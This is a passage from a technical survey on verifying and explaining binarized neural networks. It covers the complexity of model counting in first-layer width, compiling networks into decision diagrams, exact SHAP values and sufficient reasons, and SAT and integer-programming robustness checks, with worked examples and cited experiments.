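Each counter has at most R + 1 values, where R is now the largest threshold in the first layer, so the counters have at most (R + 1)^w combinations of values per input bit and about n · (R + 1)^w in total. The construction also runs the later layers 2^w times. The factor (R + 1)^w does not depend on n, which gives the FPT result for width and threshold together. Since a counter never exceeds n, the number of combinations per bit is also at most (n + 1)^w, which gives the XP result for width alone.

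For a network with 784 inputs and 5 first-layer neurons, the thresholds decide whether the method is practical:

| Largest value of a counter | Combinations per input bit, at most |
|---|---|
| 784 (no cap) | 3 × 10^14 |
| 100 | 10^10 |
| 10 | 161,051 |
| 3 | 1,024 |

Even at one byte per combination, the first row would take about 300 terabytes.

Very large thresholds are as easy as very small ones. If R is close to n, we can count false literals instead, because the neuron is certain to be off once n − R + 1 of them are false. A neuron then needs only min(R, n − R + 1) + 1 states, so with 784 inputs, thresholds of 3 and 782 both need four. De Colnet, Szeider and Zhang (2025), in *Compilation and Fast Model Counting beyond CNF*, list a bound of this form for a single counting constraint and show that it holds for every order of the inputs.

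Thresholds near n/2 require the most computation, and a neuron's threshold is there unless a bias or normalization moves it. With R = 392, five neurons still allow about 9 × 10^12 combinations.

### Why only the first layer counts

Marzouk and colleagues state their running time in terms of the largest width of any hidden layer, but their construction needs only the first layer to be narrow. As in the integer-programming method, the later layers only have to be evaluated. A first layer of 5 neurons has 32 possible outputs, so the later layers are run 32 times, even if they contain a million neurons. Marzouk and colleagues also describe removing the later layers by combining neighbouring layers in pairs. With enough parallel processors, the number of rounds this takes grows only with the logarithm of the depth.

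If a skip connection lets a later neuron read input bits directly, that neuron needs its own counter for them. At the end, we add the hidden bits it reads to that count. The exponent is then the total number of neurons, across all layers, that read the input directly.

Grey levels enlarge each counter. With 784 pixels of 256 levels and first-layer weights of −1 or +1, a neuron's sum can take any of 199,921 values. A first layer with one such neuron would still be manageable, but two neurons allow about 4 × 10^10 combinations.

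### Allowing only a few flipped bits

To check robustness, we add another counter for the number of bits that differ from the audited input. If the auditor allows k flips, we discard every combination in which this counter exceeds k. In the example, 1011 gives output 1. Of the six inputs with output 0, two are one flip away from 1011, two are two flips away, one is three flips away and one is four. Two of the four single-bit changes therefore alter the output, so the network is not robust at 1011.

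The flip counter also makes large thresholds harmless. Instead of each neuron's full count, we can store how far it differs from the count that the original input had at the same point. In a strict BNN, each flip changes this difference by exactly 1, up or down. After f flips it must be one of −f, −f + 2, …, f, which are f + 1 values. The number of combinations per input bit is therefore at most

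1^w + 2^w + … + (k + 1)^w.

This bound does not depend on n or R. For 5 neurons and 10 flips it is 381,876, which comes to about 300 million combinations over all 784 inputs, while more than 10^22 images lie within ten flips. So counting the failing inputs within k flips is FPT in w and k together, whatever the thresholds are. If some connections are missing, the difference can take up to 2f + 1 values, which gives the bound a larger base but leaves the conclusion unchanged.

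An auditor who already has the diagram for the whole input space can find the failing input nearest to an image without adding another counter. The auditor works backward from the end of the diagram and stores at each node the fewest flips needed to reach a different output from there. Each audited image takes one pass over the same diagram.

### Wide networks with small diagrams

The bound (R + 1)^w can be far above the number of combinations that occur. The n-neuron network for parity is an extreme case. All its first-layer neurons have weights of +1 and differ only in their thresholds, so they all count the ones in the input. The number of ones determines every counter, so only n + 1 combinations occur. For n = 784 that is 785, while the general bound exceeds 10^2,269. The table should contain only the 785 patterns that can occur, since listing all 2^784 is impossible. Merging reduces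 the diagram further, to two nodes per input bit, because all that matters is whether the number of ones so far is even or odd.

Neurons with the same weights can always share a counter. So can neurons with exactly opposite weights, because the true literals of one are the false literals of the other. More generally, if one neuron's row of weights is a linear combination of other rows, its sum is the same combination of their sums, and it needs no counter of its own. For example, four neurons might each give one sign to the left half of an image and one sign to the right half, covering all four pairs of signs. Two counters, one for each half, determine all four sums.

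Without caps, the exponent is therefore the rank of the first-layer weight matrix, which is the largest number of rows none of which is a combination of the others. An auditor can compute the rank quickly, but it seldom helps unless the weights have some structure, because a few long rows of random signs almost always have full rank.

If connections are missing, the order of the inputs matters too. Suppose two neurons each read a different half of 784 pixels and both have threshold 196. Reading one half after the other requires tracking at most 394 combinations, because after the first half the diagram only has to record whether the first neuron is on or off. Alternating between the halves requires up to 197 · 197 = 38,809. Finding the best order for a given function is NP-hard in general, but grouping the inputs by the neurons that read them is a sensible start.

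De Colnet and colleagues studied systems of constraints whose connections have a simple structure. They draw a graph with one point per constraint and one per variable, and join the two whenever the variable occurs in the constraint. The graph's treewidth, t, measures how far it is from being a tree, and a tree has treewidth 1. They proved that one can compile the system into a d-DNNF in time 2^O(t) times a polynomial if each constraint has at most a constant number of states, as counting constraints with small thresholds do. A d-DNNF is a restricted kind of DNNF that allows counting in linear time.

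The condition on the states is there because, for arbitrary constraints, even deciding whether a solution exists is "W[1]-hard" when the parameter is treewidth. This hardness is strong evidence that no FPT algorithm exists.

In a fully connected first layer with fewer neurons than inputs, the treewidth of that layer's graph equals its width, so this theorem gives no improvement over the counters. It helps when connections are missing throughout the network. Suppose 729 inputs feed 243 neurons in groups of three, these feed 81 neurons in groups of three, and so on down to one output. The graph is then a tree. For random inputs, we can compute each neuron's probability of being on from the probabilities of the three bits feeding it, because those bits depend on separate inputs. This takes one small calculation for each of the 364 neurons, even though the width is 243.

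### Compiling trained networks

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, compiled trained networks with first layers of up to 100 neurons, for which a table of all 2^w patterns would be impossible. Their tool works with a limited set of inputs, usually all those within r flips of an image:

- It first builds a diagram of the allowed inputs. "At most r flips" is itself a counting constraint, so this diagram is small.
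- For each first-layer neuron it builds a diagram of at most R · (n − R + 1) nodes, restricts it to the allowed inputs and links it to a new variable for the neuron's output.
- It combines the neurons' diagrams by repeatedly splitting the layer into halves. This was about twice as fast as adding one neuron at a time.
- It works out which patterns of hidden bits can occur and considers only those in the next layer.
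- After the last layer it has one diagram per class, and together these diagrams divide up the allowed inputs.

Zhang and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST digits, most of them on images reduced to 100 pixels or fewer, and tested them on one image per digit. They allowed each compilation eight hours on one processor core of a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. The four networks below form two pairs that differ internally only in the size of the first hidden layer.

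| Layer sizes | Test accuracy | Average time, 4 flips | 5 flips | 6 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–50–10 | 73.25% | 109 s | 2,293 s | 17,811 s, 5 of 10 images failed |
| 100–100–10 | 75.16% | 653 s | 17,399 s, 1 failed | All failed |
| 784–30–50–50–50–10 | 88.23% | 6.6 s | 11.6 s | 238 s |
| 784–50–50–50–50–10 | 86.95% | 16.9 s | 403 s | 11,058 s, 1 failed |

Widening the first layer from 30 to 50 neurons made compilation 35 times slower at five flips. Adding layers had no consistent effect. At four flips, compiling networks with 50 neurons in the first layer took 109 seconds with one hidden layer, 45 with two and 101 with three. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons per layer is probably the main factor, which agrees with the theory, but the evidence is thin because they trained only one network of each shape.

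Without a limit on flips, the method became impractical much sooner. A network with 36 inputs and 15 first-layer neurons took three hours and about 153 million nodes. The method did not finish in eight hours on a network with 64 inputs and 10 first-layer neurons.

A 100-pixel image has only about 4.1 million variants within four flips. Brute force would try them all in about four seconds at a million forward passes per second, a modest rate for such a small network, while compiling the 100–100–10 network took 653 seconds. At six flips, brute force would need about 21 minutes, and the tool failed on all ten images. The diagrams therefore seem to offer no advantage over brute force for counting failures in the 100-pixel networks.

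With 784 pixels, the tool is far faster than checking every variant. Checking the roughly 3 × 10^14 variants within six flips would take ten years at the same rate, while the tool took 238 seconds on average for the network with 30 first-layer neurons. This is probably because a few flips cannot change the output of most of that network's neurons. A random input makes about half of a neuron's literals true, with a standard deviation of 5 for 100 inputs and 14 for 784. If the threshold is n/2, four flips can change the output of about 57% of neurons with 100 inputs but only 22% of those with 784. By this estimate, about 57 first-layer neurons could change in the 100–100–10 network and 7 in the network with 30. These figures are rough because real images and trained weights are not random.

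The first method for compiling BNNs on a chosen set of inputs treated the network as a black box. A learning algorithm proposed a diagram, a SAT solver searched for an allowed input on which the diagram and the network disagreed, and the algorithm used that input to correct the diagram. According to Zhang and colleagues, a final diagram with m nodes requires m solver checks and about 6m² evaluations, which is about 600 million evaluations for 10,000 nodes. The method took 403 seconds for a network with 64 inputs, 5 hidden neurons and 2 classes at six flips. *BDD4BNN* took about 3 seconds for a network with 64 inputs, 10 hidden neurons and 10 classes. Counting from its diagrams was 5 to 1,340 times faster than approximate counting with a SAT-based tool.

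The diagrams showed large differences in robustness between images. For the network with 30 first-layer neurons, eight of the ten images had no failing variant within six flips. The network misclassified the image of the digit 5 even with no flips. For the image of the digit 1, more than 3% of the variants within a single flip failed.

Test accuracy did not reveal such differences. The 100–100–10 network classified 75.16% of the test images correctly, and a 100–100–50–10 network classified 77.37%. The first was safe up to four flips on the image of a 6 and one on the image of a 0. The second was safe up to one flip on the 6 and three on the 0.

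The average failure rates in the paper are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues count an input as a failure whenever the network does not assign it to the true digit, so nearly all variants of an image that the network already misclassifies can count as failures. The 100–50–20–10 network failed on 45% of inputs within two flips, but it had misclassified six of the ten original images. The average of 97% given for the 100–100–50–10 network at four flips must be a mistake, because the paper's safe distances imply a failure rate of at most 3% for four of the ten images.

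None of these networks is accurate by current standards. The best misclassifies nearly 12% of test images, compared with less than 1% for the much wider MNIST network by Courbariaux and colleagues.

Building the diagrams took most of the time, and counting afterward usually took less than ten seconds. An auditor can then reuse the diagrams for other questions. Darwiche (2023) notes in *Logic for Explainable AI* that an OBDD also yields, in linear time, the "complete reason" for a decision, a formula that covers all its sufficient reasons.

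## Explaining a single decision exactly

An auditor may have to explain one decision, such as why a network classified a particular block of houses as low-value. SHAP values assign a number to each input feature, while a sufficient reason is a set of features whose values determine the decision. We can compute both exactly for a narrow BNN, but the two sometimes differ on which features matter.

### The SHAP value of a three-input neuron

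Let x be an input with n features, and let S be a subset of them. V(S) is the network's average output when the features in S keep their values from x and all others take random values. The SHAP value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)!/n! · (V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)),

where the sum runs over all subsets S that do not contain i. If we fix the features one by one in random order, the factor with the factorials is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i. So φ_i is the average change in V at the moment we fix feature i.

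This example uses the input 110 and a majority neuron, which outputs 1 if at least two of its three inputs are 1. Each random bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Fixed features | V |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| x1 | 3/4 |
| x2 | 3/4 |
| x3 | 1/4 |
| x1, x2 | 1 |
| x1, x3 | 1/2 |
| x2, x3 | 1/2 |
| All | 1 |

With three features, the weight is 1/3 if S has no members or two, and 1/6 if it has one. This gives

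φ_1 = 1/3 · 1/4 + 1/6 · 1/4 + 1/6 · 1/4 + 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/3

φ_3 = 1/3 · (−1/4) + 1/6 · (−1/4) + 1/6 · (−1/4) + 1/3 · 0 = −1/6

and φ_2 = φ_1 by symmetry. The value of x3 is negative because x3 = 0 makes the output 1 less likely.

The three SHAP values add up to the output minus the average output, here 1 − 1/2. This rule always holds, so computing exact SHAP values is at least as hard as model counting.

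### Multiplying three chains

The formula has 2^(n−1) subsets for each feature, and each V(S) is an average over up to 2^n inputs. Marzouk and colleagues avoid listing them by going through the features in order. They first rewrite φ_i as one sum over all subsets, in which V(S) has a plus sign if S contains i and a minus sign otherwise. Three chains then work side by side:

- The subset weights need a counter k for the members of S other than i. At the end, k determines the weight k! · (n − k − 1)!/n!.
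- A switch passes on the given value x_j if feature j is in S, and a random value if it is not. It needs no memory.
- The model is the tensor train from the previous section, whose state is a combination of first-layer counter values.

The combined state pairs k with the model's state, so a model with r states gives at most n · r pairs. At each feature we add up three cases: the feature is in S, it is outside S with random value 0, or it is outside S with random value 1. In matrix terms, we multiply the matching pieces of the chains, and the result is another tensor train.

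With 784 inputs and five first-layer neurons whose thresholds are at most 3, there are 784 · 1,024, or about 800,000, pairs. Computing all 784 SHAP values takes roughly 1.5 trillion steps, which is feasible, while the original formula has 2^783 subsets per feature. Processors can also share the work by multiplying neighbouring matrices at the same time, and with polynomially many of them, the time grows only with the square of a logarithm.

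The printed construction needs one correction because it counts i as a member of S, which leaves the weight undefined when S contains every feature.

If the features are independent, an older formula makes the counter k unnecessary. Keep each feature other than i with probability q and randomize it otherwise. Let D_i(q) be the probability of output 1 when i keeps its value, minus the same probability when i is random. Owen showed in 1972 that

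φ_i = ∫ D_i(q) dq, with q running from 0 to 1.

For x1 in the majority neuron, D_1(q) = 1/4 + q²/4, and the integral is again 1/3. D_i is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so n values of q determine it. For each q, one forward and one backward pass through the tensor train give D_i(q) for every feature at once, which reduces the 1.5 trillion steps to a few billion.

### Which distributions the theorem covers

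Marzouk and colleagues proved that bounding a BNN's width makes SHAP values tractable, while bounding its depth does not. Their theorem covers independent features, empirical distributions (a list of example inputs) and distributions that are tensor trains. Tensor trains include Markov chains, in which each feature depends on the previous one. In every case, V draws the random features independently of the values of the fixed ones.

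Their hardness proof uses uniformly random inputs, so it does not cover a short list of examples. For such a list, the sum of the SHAP values gives only the average output over the list, which a few forward passes also give. A small change extends the proof to this case. We add a variable z to a 3-CNF formula, with an extra clause that requires z = 1, and explain the all-ones input against a list that contains only the all-zeros input. Since the output is 0 whenever z is 0, the SHAP value of z is a positively weighted sum of the formula's values over all assignments. It is positive exactly when the formula has a solution, so the problem is NP-hard even with one example and one hidden layer.

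A narrow first layer also limits how detailed the explanation can be. In a strict network with uniform random bits, two features are interchangeable and must have the same SHAP value if their columns of first-layer weights match after each column is multiplied by its feature's value, −1 or +1. With w first-layer neurons, there are at most 2^w different columns after this multiplication, so a network with three such neurons and 784 input pixels has at most eight different SHAP values. In the four-input example network of the previous section, x2 and x3 are interchangeable at 1011, and both have the value 1/4. The value of x4 is −1/8, and x1, which never affects the output, has the value 0.

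### A compiled housing network

Bertossi and León (2023) tested compiling a network first and explaining its decisions afterward in *Efficient Computation of Shap Explanation Scores for Neural Network Classifiers*. Their network predicts whether the median house price in a California block group is above average, using 1990 census data on 20,640 block groups. It has 13 binary inputs, one hidden layer of 13 neurons and one output neuron.

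They compiled it into a deterministic, decomposable circuit. "Deterministic" means that at most one input of any OR gate is 1 at a time, and "decomposable" means that no two inputs of an AND gate depend on the same feature. *The Tractability of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations over Deterministic and Decomposable Boolean Circuits* (2020) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for SHAP values on such circuits.

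Writing the network as a CNF formula took 1.3 hours, partly because they avoided auxiliary variables, whose later removal could make the circuit non-deterministic. The formula had 2,391 clauses, and turning it into a circuit of 18,671 nodes took less than a second. Computing all SHAP values for 100 inputs then took 4.2 minutes with the circuit, compared with 7.7 hours when they applied the SHAP formula to the network as a black box. The circuit was 110 times faster, or between five and six times faster including the time to build it.

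The experiment confirms that the method gives the same values as the formula, but it is too small to show a practical advantage. Thirteen bits have only 8,192 combinations, so a complete table of outputs has fewer entries than the circuit has nodes. From that table, one can compute every V(S) for an input by averaging over one feature at a time. This takes about 53,000 averages, and computing the SHAP values from them takes about as many differences. The whole calculation runs in well under a second.

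The result also depends on the choice of distribution. Five of the 13 bits encode the location, and in real data exactly one of these five is 1. Bertossi and León averaged over all 8,192 combinations equally, so 27 of every 32 inputs in the average have no valid location. They acknowledge that the uniform distribution ignores dependencies between features.

For wide networks, SHAP values can be estimated by sampling instead. About 74,000 random trials are enough to estimate one feature's SHAP value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. But if 784 SHAP values all have the same sign, their average is at most 0.0013 in magnitude, much smaller than that error. Reducing the error to 0.0001 takes about 740 million trials per feature. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) leaves open whether any natural class of Boolean classifiers has SHAP values that are intractable to compute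 exactly but can be approximated efficiently to within a small relative error.

### Finding a sufficient reason

A solver can check whether a set of features is a sufficient reason by searching for an input that agrees with x on those features but that the network classifies differently. If there is none, the set is sufficient. An algorithm can find a minimal reason by starting with all the features and trying to remove each in turn, keeping a removal only if the remaining set is still sufficient.

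For the four-input example network at 1011, this takes four checks:

| Feature to remove | Remaining set | Counterexample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2, x3, x4 | None | Remove |
| x2 | x3, x4 | 1111 | Keep |
| x3 | x2, x4 | 1001 | Keep |
| x4 | x2, x3 | None | Remove |

The minimal reason is therefore {x2, x3}. One pass is enough because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so a feature that could not be removed earlier still cannot be removed after others are gone.

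The order of the checks can affect the size of the result. For the function x1 ∨ (x2 ∧ x3) at 111, trying to remove x1 first leaves {x2, x3}, although {x1} alone is sufficient.

Finding the smallest reason is harder. Barceló, Monet, Pérez and Subercaseaux proved in 2020 that checking whether a multilayer network's decision has a reason with at most k features is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The class Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?", and most theorists believe it is strictly larger than NP. The same problem is NP-complete for a decision tree and in P for a single neuron. Their hardness proof encodes Boolean formulas, which a BNN can also compute gate by gate.

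For strict networks of any fixed first-layer width, finding the smallest sufficient reason also takes polynomial time. Swapping interchangeable features doesn't change whether a set is a sufficient reason, so only the number of each kind in the set matters. This leaves polynomially many cases, and the counters can check each one.

### Shorter reasons that hold for most inputs

Minimal reasons can still be too long for a person to take in, so Izza and colleagues relaxed the requirement. In a probabilistic reason, at least a fraction T of the inputs that agree with x on the set must get the same class as x.

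With this change, adding a feature can make a valid set invalid. For the majority neuron at 110, fixing x1 gives the output 1 in 75% of cases, but also fixing x3 lowers this to 50%. Removing features one at a time therefore guarantees only that no single remaining feature can be removed, and a much smaller subset may still be valid. Each step also requires a count instead of a yes-or-no answer, so Izza and colleagues used an approximate model counter and started from a minimal exact reason to reduce the number of counts.

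They trained seven BNNs, each to distinguish two MNIST digits, and explained 100 decisions per network with T = 0.99. Exact reasons took about half a second each to compute and averaged between 18.6 and 29.7 pixels, depending on the network. Probabilistic reasons averaged between 9.0 and 12.6 pixels. The largest relative reduction was for 0 versus 8, from 28.8 pixels to 10.1, and the smallest was for 2 versus 6, from 18.6 to 12.0.

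The shorter reasons took much longer to find, with averages from 28 seconds to almost six minutes. In the 0 versus 8 case, 11 of the 100 runs exceeded the time limit.

The 99% refers to images whose remaining pixels are random noise. Real handwritten digits are a tiny fraction of these images, so many of them could fall in the other 1%. An exact reason holds for every image, including real digits.

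### Whether SHAP values mislead

For the majority neuron at 110, {x1, x2} is the only minimal sufficient reason, but x3 has a SHAP value of −1/6. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal reason and irrelevant otherwise. The paper proves that, for Boolean functions with any number of variables, an irrelevant feature can have a larger SHAP value than a relevant one.

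According to *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), an irrelevant feature can even have the largest absolute SHAP value. For example, a BNN with two hidden neurons can compute x1 ∧ (x2 ∨ x3 ∨ x4) if connections may be missing. On the input 1000, the output is 0 because x2, x3 and x4 are all 0. These three form the only minimal reason, so x1 is irrelevant. But the SHAP value of x1 is 17/64, while those of the other three are −15/64 each.

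A relevant feature can also have a SHAP value of zero. Suppose the output is x2 if x1 is 1, and x3 if x1 is 0. At 111, {x1, x2} is a minimal reason, so x1 is relevant. Fixing x1 raises the average output by 1/4 if only x2 is fixed, lowers it by 1/4 if only x3 is fixed, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. These two changes cancel, so the SHAP value of x1 is 0.

One defence of SHAP values is that they measure something different from relevance, so the two need not agree. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this defence and replies that it is hard to see what meaning SHAP values could have that would not mislead decision-makers. It also quotes a common justification for them, that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0.

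That justification is true of features that never affect the output, but false if "influence" means relevance to the decision at hand. In the example with 17/64, the SHAP value reflects a real effect, because x1 = 1 raises the probability of output 1 from 7/16 to 7/8 when the other bits are unknown, but this does not explain why the output was 0. So the defence is right about the mathematics, but the critics have good reason to object to reading SHAP values as a ranking of what caused a decision.

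Ignoring values whose sign opposes the decision does not solve the problem. One counterexample is the function that is 1 only on 111, 011 and 100. At 111, x1 has a SHAP value of +1/24 even though the only minimal reason, {x2, x3}, does not include it.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues had raised doubts earlier in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), arguing that fixing the mathematical problems requires further complexity, such as causal reasoning. Marzouk and colleagues say that they analyse SHAP because it is widely used, and that they do not set out to defend its foundations.

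The critics have since tried to repair the score. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) examines whether a different definition could avoid the problem, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the choice of V, not to Shapley's way of averaging. For example, we could set V(S) to 1 if S fixes the decision and to 0 otherwise. Irrelevant features then always get 0, and in the example with 17/64 the other three features get 1/3 each. However, computing a single V(S) is then co-NP-hard for wide networks. Work on a corrected score continued in 2026 under the name nuSHAP, the subject of the conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

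### What an auditor can conclude

An exact SHAP value measures how much a feature's value shifts the average output under a particular distribution. Auditors can use it to choose which features to examine more closely, provided they also report the distribution. But a decision may still depend on a feature with a SHAP value of 0, and a feature with a large SHAP value may not have been necessary for the decision.

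If a sufficient reason for refusing a loan leaves out the applicant's postcode, changing the postcode, alone or together with other omitted features, could not have reversed the refusal. Another minimal sufficient reason may still include the postcode, so one reason is not enough to show that the postcode is irrelevant.

For that, the auditor needs all the minimal reasons, or the complete reason that Darwiche derives from a decision diagram. In the example where x1 selects between x2 and x3, the complete reason at 111 is x2 ∧ (x1 ∨ x3). It contains x1 even though the SHAP value of x1 is 0. It also shows that the smallest changes that reverse the decision are flipping x2 alone or flipping x1 and x3 together.

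## Checking robustness of wide networks with solvers

If a network has hundreds of neurons in its first hidden layer, compiling it into a diagram usually takes too much time and memory. An auditor can instead ask only whether any allowed change to a single image would change the network's decision. A solver searches for such a change and stops when it finds one or has ruled them all out. The search can take exponential time in the worst case, but solvers have answered the question for many images on networks with 100 to 500 neurons per layer.

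### Writing the query

The four-input network that we turned into a diagram outputs 1 at 1011. To ask whether flipping at most one bit can change this, we write one constraint for each neuron and two for the question itself:

- h1 is 1 exactly when at least three of x1, x2, ¬x3 and x4 are true.
- h2 is 1 exactly when at least two of x1, ¬x2, x3 and ¬x4 are true.
- g1 is 1 exactly when at least one of h1 and h2 is true.
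- g2 is 1 exactly when at least one of ¬h1 and ¬h2 is true.
- The output o is 1 exactly when both g1 and g2 are true.
- At least three of x1, ¬x2, x3 and x4 are true, so the input differs from 1011 in at most one bit.
- o is 0.

Any input that satisfies all seven constraints is a failing input. One is 1111, which turns on both h1 and h2, so g2 and o are 0.

Now suppose that only x1 and x4 may change. We replace the sixth constraint with x2 = 0 and x3 = 1. Neuron 1 then has at most two true literals and neuron 2 has at least two, so h1 is 0, h2 is 1 and o has to be 1. The constraints contradict each other, which proves that the network is robust to these changes.

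For a network with ten classes, the last constraint requires some wrong class to get the highest score. Some studies let each pixel in an image change by up to a fixed number of grey levels, while others limit the total change over all pixels.

### Clauses for a SAT solver

A SAT solver accepts only clauses, so each counting constraint needs a translation. Narodytska and colleagues use a sequential counter. For a neuron with literals l_1 to l_n and cardinality threshold R, they add a variable r(i, j) that is true exactly when at least j of the first i literals are true. Two rules define these variables:

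r(i, 1) = l_i ∨ r(i−1, 1)

r(i, j) = (l_i ∧ r(i−1, j−1)) ∨ r(i−1, j) for j ≥ 2

By the second rule, there are at least j true literals among the first i if there were already j before, or if there were j − 1 and l_i is true. The neuron's output is r(n, R). For neuron 1 above and the input 1111, the variables are:

| Literal read | Value | At least 1 | At least 2 | At least 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
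| x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ¬x3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second rule becomes four clauses:

- ¬l_i ∨ ¬r(i−1, j−1) ∨ r(i, j)
- ¬r(i−1, j) ∨ r(i, j)
- ¬r(i, j) ∨ l_i ∨ r(i−1, j)
- ¬r(i, j) ∨ r(i−1, j−1) ∨ r(i−1, j)

The first rule becomes three clauses. Adding R + 1 clauses for the first literal and two that link r(n, R) to the neuron's output bit gives a total of

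4(n − 1)(R − 1) + 3(n − 1) + R + 3

clauses and n · R extra variables. Neuron 1 needs 39 clauses. A neuron with 784 inputs and R = 392 needs about 1.2 million.

A robustness query is usually much smaller, because most input bits cannot change. Suppose 50 of the 784 bits are free and 380 of the fixed literals are true. The neuron's output then depends only on whether at least 12 of the 50 free literals are true, which takes 2,318 clauses to encode.

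Fixed bits simplify later layers less. The 2018 experiments used a network with hidden layers of 200, 100, 100 and 100 neurons. If every threshold is half the number of inputs, the last three hidden layers need about 12 million clauses and 3 million extra variables. The largest formula in the study was about that size, but the average was 5 million clauses, probably because many hidden bits were fixed too.

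### Two ways to reduce the search

Narodytska and colleagues also split the formula after the first hidden layer. One part describes the allowed images and the first layer, and the other describes the remaining layers and the wrong decision. The search then runs in a loop:

1. Find an allowed image and its pattern of first-layer bits.
2. Check whether this pattern leads to a wrong decision. If it does, the image is a failing input.
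3. If it does not, find a subset of the bits that already rules out a wrong decision, and forbid that combination from then on.
4. Repeat until a failing input turns up or no allowed pattern remains.

In the example where only x1 and x4 may change, the only possible pattern is 01. It leads to output 1, so the loop forbids it and ends after one round. With w first-layer neurons, the loop could take up to 2^w rounds, but each forbidden combination usually removes many patterns.

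On 200 MNIST images, with a limit of 300 seconds each, the loop solved 171 to 188 queries, depending on the allowed change, and the SAT solver without the loop solved 180 to 191. On rotated digits, the loop solved more, 197 or 198 against 179 to 196 for the SAT solver alone. The baseline, an integer-programming solver, solved fewer queries in every test.

Cheng and colleagues make the formula itself smaller by sharing counts between neurons. If a group of a neurons gives the same weights to b inputs, sharing saves (a − 1) · b counting steps. Two neurons with random weights agree on about half of their inputs, so with 784 inputs, sharing would save about 392 of 1,568 steps. They choose the groups greedily and don't search for the best ones.

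Without shared counts, the solver ran out of memory on all four queries for a traffic-sign network with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, although the machine had 250 gigabytes. Each query took between nine and ten minutes with shared counts. The solver found an input that satisfied the condition in all four cases, so these queries did not test whether it could prove that no such input exists.

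Jia and Rinard later built counting constraints directly into a SAT solver, together with a training method that makes the networks easier to check.

### Integer programming and its loose relaxation

An integer program consists of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let p be the number of true literals of a neuron and h its output bit. Two inequalities express the counting constraint:

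p ≥ R · h

p ≤ (R − 1) + (n − R + 1) · h

The constraints require p to be between R and n if h is 1, and between 0 and R − 1 if h is 0. They are called "big-M" constraints, after the large constant that switches off each inequality when it should not apply. In *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem*, Kim and Luedtke (2025) prove that an equivalent pair is exact for weights of −1, 0 and 1, and give a version for grey-level inputs.

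The solver maximizes the lead of a wrong class over the right one. It starts with a relaxation, in which h may be any number between 0 and 1, which is quick to solve. The result is an upper limit on the true lead. If the limit is 0 or less, the network is robust at this image. Otherwise the solver picks a neuron, tries h = 0 and h = 1 separately, and repeats the process on each subproblem.

The relaxation barely constrains a neuron whose count is near its threshold. With n = 100 and R = 50, a neuron with 49 true literals is off, but its relaxed h can be anything from 0 to 0.98. With 50 true literals the neuron is on, but h can be anything from 0.02 to 1. The relaxation therefore allows almost any output for such neurons, which makes the upper limit on the lead far too high.

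Kim and Luedtke tighten the relaxation one layer at a time:

- They look for neurons whose output cannot change. If the allowed change is too small to move a first-layer sum across its threshold, they fix that neuron's bit. In later layers they do the same, assuming the most favourable values for all bits that are still free.
- They look for pairs of neurons in the same layer that exclude each other. To test whether neurons i and k can both be on, they maximize the count of neuron i while requiring neuron k to be on. If the count stays below the threshold of neuron i, they add the inequality h_i + h_k ≤ 1. Similar tests cover the other three combinations of on and off.

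Each test involves only one layer and no big-M constraints, so it is much easier than the original problem. The two neurons from earlier, with 100 inputs and thresholds 80 and 71, show how much a pair inequality can tighten the relaxation. They can never both be on, because that would require their counts to add up to at least 151, and the maximum is 150. But the relaxation allows counts of 80 and 70, which let h1 be 1 and h2 be 70/71. The pair inequality lowers the largest possible sum of h1 and h2 from about 1.99 to 1.

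Kim and Luedtke also replace the nine problems, one for each wrong class, with a single problem that includes the choice of class. For a network with hidden layers of 300 and 200 neurons, this reduced the average time from 1,421 to 359 seconds.

The comparison covered 445 queries on nine MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per query. Solving the single problem without further inequalities answered 376 queries, in 212 seconds on average. Fixing neurons raised the number to 388, and adding pair inequalities raised it to 431, with an average time of 25.5 seconds. The average number of subproblems fell from about 9,200 to 7. An older method, which adds the tightest possible inequalities for each neuron separately, answered only 370 queries.

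The improvements also let them verify larger changes. A total change of 1 means turning one black pixel white, or changing 255 pixels by one grey level each. For the largest network, with layers of 500, 300, 200 and 100 neurons, the average total change they could verify rose from 0.64 with nine separate problems to 2.17 with one and 3.88 with all the inequalities.

Simpler encodings can be enough for easy queries. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, used plain big-M constraints on a BNN with black-and-white inputs. Each MNIST query took about 0.2 seconds, compared with 5 to 7 seconds for a different tool on a non-binarized network. They do not give the network widths, so these times are hard to compare with those in other studies.

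### What a semidefinite bound can certify

Another approach is to compute a better bound instead of the exact answer. *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues, 2024) describes each neuron with polynomials. If s is a neuron's sum and h its activation, −1 or +1, then h² = 1 and h · s ≥ 0. The task is to find the smallest margin by which the right class outscores a given wrong one. If this margin is positive, the network can never choose that wrong class.

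Minimizing over such polynomials is as hard as the original problem. The semidefinite relaxation treats each product of two variables as a new variable and keeps only some of the relations between them, mainly that squares of sums are never negative.

For example, if a, b and c are each −1 or +1, the smallest value of ab + bc + ca is −1, because the three products cannot all be −1. If we treat the products as independent numbers between −1 and 1, we get a lower bound of −3. We get a better bound from (a + b + c)², which is never negative and equals 3 + 2(ab + bc + ca), so ab + bc + ca is at least −1.5. This proves that ab + bc + ca is always greater than −2, but not that it is always greater than −1.2, which is also true.

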